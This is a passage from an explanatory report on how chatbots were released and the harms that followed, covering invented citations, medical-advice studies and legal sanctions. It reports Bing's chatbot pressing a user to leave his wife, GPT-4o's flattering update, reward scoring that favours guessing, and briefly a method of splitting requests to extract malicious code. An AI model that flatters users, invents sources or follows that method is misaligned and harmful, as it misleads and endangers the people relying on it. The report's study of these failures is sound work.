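Because the products differed in all these ways, nobody can say exactly how much each difference mattered. The promise and the audience explain the most, since they account for the anger at ordinary errors as well as offensive ones. Meta responded by restricting access to its next model, Llama. In February 2023 it asked researchers to fill in a form to obtain the model, though somebody leaked the parameters a week later. LeCun cited the "vitriol" over Galactica as the reason for the restriction.

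### False answers in 2025 and 2026

Galactica's scores come from a 2022 model that could not look anything up. Many current chatbots can search the web and open a paper before citing it, so the old figures don't show how often they invent references, though they still do sometimes. Kalai and colleagues reported in September 2025 that hallucinations persisted in the best systems, and *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes even the most sophisticated models as producing them routinely. The 2026 paper is a mathematical study of which abstract languages a program can generate when it is allowed a given error rate, so it does not measure any chatbot's accuracy.

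A model can still hallucinate even when it has the right document. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) defines hallucination as plausible language with too little grounding in the input, the retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge. One of its tests checks whether a model follows the practical constraints stated in a question when familiar word associations point to a different answer.

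Developers could reduce false answers by training models to say when they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Another answers 70, gets 65 right and 5 wrong, and declines the rest. A test that counts only correct answers puts the first model ahead by 80 to 65, although that model gives four times as many false answers. If the test deducted two points for each wrong answer, the second would win by 55 to 40. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the leading tests to change their scoring, since adding a separate test for hallucination would not stop them from rewarding guesses.

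The people who should catch invented references sometimes fail to. Lawyers have put them in court filings, and in March 2026 Retraction Watch reported on an article in a Springer journal that cited many nonexistent papers. The author said that she had submitted the wrong reference list, but her first replacement contained more nonexistent papers. Retraction Watch says that such cases frequently come from language models, though that does not prove that one caused this case. One article cannot establish an error rate, but it does show that Black was right to worry about invented references reaching real journals, because the article had presumably passed an editor or reviewer who could have looked the papers up.

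## ChatGPT and Bing: release as a way to prepare society

In the months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published a general defence of releasing imperfect models. It had held GPT-2 back to give society time, but by 2023 it argued that people would prepare for strong models only if they could first use weaker ones.

### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives the fullest version of the argument. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and it thought a gradual transition to such systems would be better than a sudden one. If it released each model along the way, people would experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, governments could write rules, and everyone could work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI thought planning without this experience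 would be hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Its *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) adds that a developer can learn only so much in a laboratory because it can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model.

For this to work, people have to learn something useful from the weaker models, and those models have to do little irreversible harm. People also need enough time between releases to act on what they have learned.

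The argument also assumes that AI improves in fairly small steps. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later made this explicit. If abilities jump suddenly, developers can only practise by treating weak models with exaggerated caution, which is how the company now explains its handling of GPT-2. If abilities grow steadily, the current model is a good guide to the next. But even steady growth can bring new kinds of danger. For example, learning to check ChatGPT's quotations doesn't prepare people for a model that can break into computers.

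OpenAI accepted that the argument might not always hold. It wrote that it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, for instance because releases helped malicious people or sped up an unsafe race. As with GPT-2, it did not say what evidence would show that this had happened.

### What people learned from ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect feedback, not as a way to prepare society. It ran a contest in which users who reported problems could win up to $500 in credits. The announcement mentioned iterative deployment only as a way for the company to improve its models. OpenAI's staff also expected a small audience. Willison (2023) quotes a press account of a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days.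 Some of the company's safety staff did not realise the launch had happened.

Schools had no warning either, but they reacted quickly. In early January 2023, New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices, though pupils could still use it at home. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block and wrote that the first reaction had overlooked how the technology could help teachers and pupils.

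This is good evidence that people learn from exposure. OpenAI had recorded no such change in schools during its months of warnings about GPT-2. The largest school district in the United States blocked ChatGPT within six weeks of its release and reconsidered the block within six months. But the district had mainly learned that a block was a poor policy, and it still had to work out how to set homework that a chatbot could not do.

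The same exposure to a chatbot can make one person more careful and another less careful, because individual users learn only from the mistakes they notice. If a tenant catches a chatbot inventing a clause in her lease, she will probably check the next answer. If she misses the mistake and nothing bad happens for a while, she learns to trust the chatbot more.

### Bing's strange conversations

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to people on a waiting list. Users soon published bizarre conversations with it. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and scolded him for disagreeing. In a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, it called itself Sydney, told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

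Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February the company limited conversations to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. It relaxed the limits in steps over the following months.

The limit on conversation length worked because a chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After an hour of talk about secret wishes, a dramatic reply becomes likely, and each one makes the next more likely. A short conversation ends before this builds up. Microsoft could therefore suppress the fault within days, without retraining the model.

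The Bing launch supports OpenAI's argument in some ways, because public use exposed a fault, the harm was slight, and Microsoft admitted it had not fully foreseen people using a search tool for social entertainment. However, a few testers could have found the same fault before the launch by talking to the chatbot for two hours. Microsoft also learned of the problem quickly because the conversations were so odd that people published them. There is no such signal when a user slowly becomes attached to a chatbot, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o in 2025.

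### Six months of testing GPT-4

In March 2023 Microsoft revealed that Bing's chatbot had been running on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released under its own name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI therefore already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model. It spent more than six months trying to make GPT-4 safer before releasing it on 14 March.

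By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to produce factual content. These figures compare two different models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the six months of work. The 82% figure is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 1.8% and a fall from 1% to 0.18% are both 82% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many failures.

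The safeguards were still easy to get around. Later that month Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that a criminal could get malicious code from ChatGPT by splitting the request into harmless-looking steps, according to *Rage Against the Intelligent Machines* in Communications of the ACM. Bing had shown that a model could behave badly in a partner's product even after months of testing at OpenAI. Testing reduced the number of bad answers people saw, and release exposed faults that the tests had missed, so a developer needs both.

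### Whether a release can be undone

Italy showed that a government could reverse a release. On 31 March 2023, its data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said the company had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The company's rules required users to be 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, but on 5 April it was still "looking into verification options".

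The authority then gave OpenAI a chance to address its concerns, Analytics India Magazine reported. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after a four-week block, with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The block worked because the authority already had a law to enforce and staff to enforce it, and because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers. It could not remove what the model had already learned from people's data.

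A similar block would now disrupt far more people, because ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. This growth also means that even a rare harm can affect many people. If one user in a million came to serious harm each week (an invented rate), that would be 100 people a week in 2023 and 1,200 in 2026, even if the product had become no more dangerous.

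Still, early critics feared much worse than what followed. Gary Marcus suggested in 2023 that terrorism aided by language models and mass propaganda might lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate spread of pathogens worse than Covid-19. Nothing like that had happened by 2026. OpenAI's claim that the stakes were relatively low was roughly right about catastrophes, but the early chatbots did mislead people.

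### Whether there was time to adjust

OpenAI's argument is weakest on timing. The company released GPT-4, a stronger model, 104 days after ChatGPT, when New York's schools were still blocking ChatGPT and had not decided what to do about it.

Universities had the same difficulty. AIhub's *#AIES2023* (2023) reports that at a conference panel that August, the computer scientist Kate Larson joked that she wished companies would release models more slowly, because she had no time to change how she assessed students. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar on the same panel, preferred voluntary guidelines to regulation because he thought governments move too slowly to keep up. If he is right, the rules that OpenAI expected people to write during a gradual transition would also tend to arrive late.

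Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objects that a company serious about gradual change would release a model, wait for society to adapt, and only then release the next. OpenAI instead spent the months before GPT-4's release working on the model, and did not base the release date on evidence about schools, courts or anyone else. Waiting for society to adapt would require a way to tell when it has, which nobody had. But before releasing another model, OpenAI could at least have asked a few school districts and universities whether they had a policy for the existing one.

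Waiting would also have achieved less if competitors had kept going. Fortune (2023) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worried in March that other developers would not put the same safety limits on their models. He said society had "a limited amount of time to figure out how to react". Yet OpenAI's own release had shortened that time, so releasing early to give society more practice may also leave it less time to prepare. When ChatGPT appeared, Google was still keeping LaMDA from the general public, and its sister company DeepMind had decided against releasing a chatbot called Sparrow, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Within three months Google was demonstrating Bard.

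OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* later compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems such as seatbelts around it. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the United States first required seatbelts in new cars in 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T.

### The call for a pause

On 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against technologies that could threaten humanity's survival, published an open letter with more than 1,000 initial signatories. They asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The signatories included Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who later led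 the *International AI Safety Report*.

Communications of the ACM quotes Bengio's reasons for signing. He was worried about what people with bad intentions, or people "simply unaware of the consequences of their actions", might do with GPT-4 and its successors. He did not think GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. His worry was mostly about society, but the proposed protocols covered the design and development of AI systems. They might have made later models harder to misuse, but they would not have taught unaware users about those consequences, and everyone could have gone on using ChatGPT and GPT-4 throughout the pause.

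One day later the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, asked for nearly the opposite. In a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, it called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety" and sought to suspend the deployment of OpenAI's GPT products. That would have stopped public release but not research. A suspension would have addressed Bengio's worry better than the letter's proposal, because it would have protected unaware users immediately. But it would also have ended the experience that those users were learning from, according to OpenAI. A suspension would have been worthwhile only if something replaced that experience, such as teaching in schools or trials with small groups.

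United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* proposes a version of this in which developers would have given AI to scientists first and then to the public in phases, starting with low-risk uses, while governments set up teaching, rules and ways to verify content. The article concedes that open-weight models and competition made full restriction impractical. They would also have made a phased release hard to enforce. At the August panel, Roxana Daneshjou, a physician and AI researcher, suggested more narrowly that only high-risk uses should need a regulatory framework before release. That would be easier to enforce, since a regulator could oversee hospitals without controlling every developer.

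The leading laboratories did not agree to a pause. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which was developing a rival to ChatGPT in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that a pause had "made little sense back then", although he now wanted developers to slow down. He says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

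Amodei's reply answers the letter's main proposal well, since a safety protocol written for GPT-4 would probably have missed many of the problems that appeared by 2026. But his reply concerns only what engineers could have done. Teachers and regulators could have done a lot with six months in 2023, whether or not the models could deceive anyone. Amodei writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and this was just as true in 2023.

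### The question of consent

Critics also complained that nobody had asked the public. The United Nations University article calls the release one of the largest uncontrolled social experiments in history. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote in The Conversation that 64.6% of US adults in their 2020 survey wanted the public to have a say in how society applies scientific research and technology. OpenAI agreed in principle, writing in April 2023 that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops, and that using its models had helped people join the discussion more effectively.

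People who sign up for ChatGPT have chosen to use it, and they can judge it better than people who have only read about it. But teachers who have to mark machine-written essays did not make that choice, and neither did the patients Daneshjou described, who did not know that their clinics were using GPT-4 to write replies to them. OpenAI's feedback form let users complain about an answer, but it gave these teachers and patients no say in whether or when OpenAI released the model.

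### What AI researchers thought in 2022

The Wisconsin group also surveyed almost 2,200 researchers who had published on AI, and found that 75.9% did not think society was prepared for the potential effects of AI applications and 90.3% expected unintended consequences.

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) appears to describe the same survey. The research team emailed 29,655 authors at US institutions in March and April 2022, and about 8% responded. People worried about AI's effects on society may have been more willing to answer the 15-minute survey, although Bao found no sign of strong self-selection when comparing early and late respondents. Respondents rated a single statement, "we are prepared for the potential effects of AI applications", on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. It is unclear from the published figure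 whether the 75.9% includes people who chose the middle.

These researchers answered at least seven months before ChatGPT existed, so their concern was on record before the launch and OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. But their answers can't show that ChatGPT came too early, because they predate it and cover AI in general. The same questionnaire also asked about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's own argument also started from the premise that society was unprepared, and the researchers did not say whether society would prepare faster with a model or without one.

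### What the public knew by late 2025

A better test is what people knew after three years with chatbots. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. The table shows how respondents reacted to five statements about AI's mistakes.

| Statement | Right | Neutral | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong (true) | 74.4% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
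| AI with an internet connection never makes things up (false) | 67.6% | 23.7% | 8.6% |
| AI may get a factual question wrong (true) | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written (false) | 50.9% | 31.1% | 18.0% |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way (false) | 48.7% | 36.4% | 14.9% |

On the day it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI admitted that the chatbot could give wrong answers that sounded real. Most Americans later learned about this fault, many of them from experience, as 53.3% said that AI had given them such an answer. This fits OpenAI's claim that people learn about AI by being exposed to it. But Eom and colleagues give no earlier answers to the same questions, so we can't tell how much people learned from using chatbots, how much they learned from the news, and how much they already suspected.

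People were less sure about when AI makes mistakes. Only about half rejected the idea that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer. That belief is dangerous because it gives careful users a reason not to check. A person who carefully words a question about her lease may trust the answer more, although the model can still invent a clause.

Respondents were also more likely to see a serious risk to society than to themselves. Some 40.3% called generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only about 23% said the same of the risk to themselves. Some people may be right to see less risk to themselves, because they rarely use it or use it only for trivial things. For the rest, knowing that chatbots make mistakes is of little use if they expect those mistakes to affect somebody else.

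## Medical advice and court filings: users who cannot yet use a capable model

A person who knows that chatbots make mistakes can still use one badly, by leaving out a relevant fact or by acting on its answer without checking. Researchers have studied the first problem closely in people seeking medical advice, and judges have documented the second among lawyers. In both fields, an expert can later determine the right answer, which makes it easier to separate the user's mistakes from the model's.

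### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache on an evening out. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant then played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions on which they based it.

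The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot built on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's open-weight Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one condition from the doctors' list appeared at each stage.

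| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, who had no chatbot. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right course of action. About 43% of all responses to that question were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

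The fall from 95% to under 35% overstates how badly the users did. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. A model could therefore score well by listing many conditions, whereas participants listed 1.33 on average. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action, the decision that matters most, only 56.3% of the time, so a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice would still often have gone to the wrong place.

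Participants who used the chatbots were worse at identifying what was wrong than those who used a search engine, and no better at choosing where to seek care. This is a good reason not to promote a chatbot as a medical adviser, but a weaker reason to withhold one altogether, because participants' choice of care, which determines most of the harm, did not get measurably worse.

### Where the conversations failed

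Some of the problems arose because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Another gave part of a US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

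In one alarming example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. The scenario was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. The model correctly told one participant to seek emergency care. It told the other that the cause might be a migraine or tension headache and that they should rest in a dark, quiet room, according to the exchange printed in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Bean and colleagues use the pair to show that models respond inconsistently to similar messages. But only the first participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The second had no way of knowing that this mattered, and the model did not ask how the headache started, as a doctor would have.

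Participants also struggled to use the suggestions they got. The models' responses included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Two participants seemed to judge the model as they would a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, steering the conversation back after the model misinterpreted their messages.

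### Why tests of the model alone miss this

Developers often test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. The question writer has already selected and organized the relevant facts, which in practice is much of a doctor's work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases after only reading the referral letter and questioning the patient. Exams also don't test whether a patient would act on a correct answer.

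Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the matching scenario right.

They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The simulated patients and real people named the right conditions in different scenarios, so a developer could not have used the simulation to find the scenarios in which people do badly.

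### Criticisms and newer models

The participants were not ill and had to pick details out of a written description, whereas someone with gallstones can feel where it hurts. A real patient might give a chatbot better information, or might be too frightened to describe the pain clearly. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) also points out that the earlier controlled studies used hand-selected scenarios, and that little was known about how people use chatbots for their own health problems.

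The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to do better on medical tests but did not know whether users would benefit. Later studies partly answer that question.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot on 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. Four others interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses, using either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions the model chose. Accuracy was 28% higher on average with an interview. The two versions with standard questions gave a list of five diagnoses, which in 77.5% of cases included the one the participant later reported from a doctor or nurse.

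This is good evidence that a chatbot can get more useful information from people by asking for it. However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and did not test whether users understood it or went to the right place. In the Oxford experiment, about half of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. Breda and colleagues also had no group without AI. Their model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was no longer new by 2026, and most of them worked at Google, which made it.

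Newer models still do much better on exams than on patients' own questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 90% on licensing questions and 41% on the opening questions of real patients, taken from an online forum where physicians reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a product made for health advice, and found that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could treat at home. Those tests used written cases instead of real users, so the errors came from the product.

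*PatientAgentBench* (2026) is more encouraging. It rated GPT-5.5 near the top of its scale for matching the length and tone of answers to the situation. But it is also a benchmark, and Bean and colleagues found that benchmarks did not predict what happened when people used the models. The newer results suggest that the conversations have improved, but they do not show that people make better decisions afterward.

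### Lawyers and invented cases

Many lawyers have submitted court filings that cite cases a chatbot invented, even though lawyers can catch a chatbot's mistakes more easily than patients can. They know where to look up a case, and US court rules already make them responsible for what they file.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which the judge recounts in detail in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, who was doing the legal work for Mata, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he asked ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine", for cases in which the deadline had not applied. ChatGPT made them up, much as Galactica had made up references.

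Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up the cases, and Avianca's lawyers then told the court they could not find them. When the judge demanded copies, LoDuca filed excerpts that Schwartz had got from ChatGPT, including one whose legal analysis the judge called "gibberish". In June 2023, Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases. He wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had owned up early.

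An invented case reaches a judge only if the model produces it and nobody on the lawyer's side looks it up. Either man could have stopped the filing, since Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. He searched for the full text of one case, could not find it, and did not mention this.

Schwartz and LoDuca skipped the check for different reasons. Schwartz testified that he did not think ChatGPT could invent a case, so a short lesson about chatbots might have prevented his mistake. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and never asked how he had done the research. The same lesson would have helped LoDuca little unless it had also taught him to check other people's work.

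### Three years of warnings

If people learn from exposure, as OpenAI argued, lawyers should have learned from *Mata*. Willison (2025) had expected the publicity to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but later called this assumption naive.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of such cases. MPR News (2025) reported that it had 206 entries in July 2025. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a legal software company, reported 2,184 for 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. On these figures, the database grew by about four cases a day up to May and five a day after that.

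The database shows that publicity was not enough to stop the problem, but it does not show that lawyers became more careless. Its count includes people who represented themselves and, with a few exceptions, covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. The count rises when more people use chatbots, when judges get better at spotting fakes, and when Charlotin learns of older cases. Nobody has a matching count of filings that people wrote with AI and checked properly, so the failure rate could have fallen while the number of failures grew.

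Courts have become less willing to accept ignorance of AI's risks as an excuse for errors in court filings. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," the judge wrote. These errors also harm people who never chose to use the chatbot. In a January 2026 ruling that AFP quotes, Judge Linda Kevins of New York said that they waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party.

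### Automation complacency

The problem may not disappear as models invent fewer cases, because people tend to check a machine less carefully when it usually works, a tendency called automation complacency. LoDuca trusted his colleague Schwartz in much the same way.

Complacency is partly a sensible response to the time it takes to check. Suppose a lawyer needs two minutes to look up a citation. If one in ten is false, she spends 20 minutes for each fake she finds, but if one in a thousand is false, she spends more than 33 hours and will probably stop long before that. Yet a fake she misses can do her client as much damage as it would if fakes were common.

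Whether a better model helps depends on how well people were checking the old one. In an invented example, a careful law firm uses a model that gets 10% of citations wrong. The firm misses a tenth of these errors, so 1% of the citations it files are false. A better model gets only 2% wrong, but the firm checks less carefully and misses 80% of the errors, so the share of false citations it files rises to 1.6%.

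Complacency does less harm to a patient who can hardly check the advice, because he catches few errors anyway. Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time and he misses 90% of the errors, so that he accepts wrong advice in 9% of uses. If the better model is wrong 2% of the time and he stops checking altogether, that figure still falls to 2%. Better models should therefore reduce the harm per use for most patients, while careful professionals could lose some or all of the gain. In both cases, total harm can still grow if people use the model more often or for more serious decisions.

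In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right without it, physicians resisted the wrong advice 92% of the time if it came with no source they thought supported it, but only 35% of the time if it came with one. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, a citation does not guarantee that a reader will catch a mistake, and it may make the reader less likely to catch it.

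The physicians were still more accurate overall with the model than without it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found more benefit than harm. Physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses with AI help, and for every senior doctor these corrections outweighed the right diagnoses that AI turned wrong. These results count against the claim that over-reliance cancels the benefit of a good model, but they only compare doctors with and without a model. To test directly whether doctors become complacent as a model improves, researchers would have to follow the same doctors for months while their model got better.

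### Training, design and testing

Training works best where somebody can require it and the right habit is simple. Law firms can tell their staff to open every case they cite, and courts can make lawyers confirm that they have done so. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a new US court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. A fixed rule suits this problem better than a general warning because it applies even when a lawyer trusts the tool. Such a rule is also necessary with specialist products. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

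Patients are much harder to train, because no employer can require it and someone with a sudden headache will not take a course first. Developers can show them warnings instead. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment from November 2026, randomly assigned people to five conditions to study how risk communication affects trust in health chatbots. But it measured trust and confidence, and a warning that makes people less confident does not show them which answers are wrong.

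Changing the product is more promising, and is mostly the developers' job. A health chatbot can interview the user, as SymptomAI did, and then give one clear instruction about where to go. Kerstin Denecke, a professor in Bern, said in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* that a medical chatbot should take a structured history and recognise emergencies reliably, but should not attempt a diagnosis. Google has tried an even more limited tool, described in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). It helps people prepare for an appointment and writes questions for them to ask, so that a clinician sees the patient before anybody acts on a mistake.

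A developer or a court could automatically check every legal citation against a database of real decisions. Charlotin has built such a checker. It would have caught the fake citations in *Mata*, but a program that only confirms a case exists would miss a real case that does not support the argument. Lawyers might also read less carefully once their citations had passed the check.

Developers can find out whether such changes work only by testing them on the people who will use them. In a University of Oxford statement (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers, compares this to clinical trials for new medicines. He is right about the need for evidence, but a chatbot trial can be much faster and cheaper than a drug trial. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. Staff and software cost extra, but a large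 developer could easily afford to repeat such a test for each major model. Universities can run these tests too, though the Oxford results appeared sixteen months after the last participant had finished, when newer models had already replaced the ones tested. Regulators could require the test for products that offer medical advice.

A developer could not test every use of a general chatbot this way, but it could start with health, where demand is high and mistakes are dangerous. It could do so without a general release. Google offered SymptomAI only to people who had agreed to take part in research, and still learned from thousands of conversations that the design that let the user lead was the worst of the five it tried.

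## GPT-4o: a flattering model, attached users and a developer that missed the signs

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024, that made it agree with users far too readily. This fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. It is harder to catch when someone asks whether to leave a job or trust a relative, because the answer is harder to check than medical or legal advice and the person may mainly want to hear that they are right. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but it had more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o itself because some users had become attached to it.

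### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see it was misbehaving. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions added to every ChatGPT conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday engineers began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

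OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation from the same week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published the fuller account on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the second to the reports engineers write after a service breaks down.

Public use exposed the fault in about three days, which fits OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. OpenAI also replaced the model quickly, because it ran on the company's own computers. Still, the update reached all of ChatGPT's users before anyone at OpenAI knew what was wrong with it. A slower rollout might have revealed the same fault while exposing far fewer people to it.

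### How approval became flattery

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model by training it further, first on examples of ideal answers. The model then answers many requests, a scoring system rates its answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public rulebook for model behaviour), and whether users like it.

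For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total. After many such comparisons, the model learns to agree with people in general, even if nobody wanted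 a flattering model.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record what a user thinks just after reading an answer. A user who liked the model's business advice is unlikely to go back and change the rating if the business fails a year later. OpenAI's first account blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. User ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. How much they contributed to the sycophancy in April is unclear, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for their weight. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

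### What the tests missed

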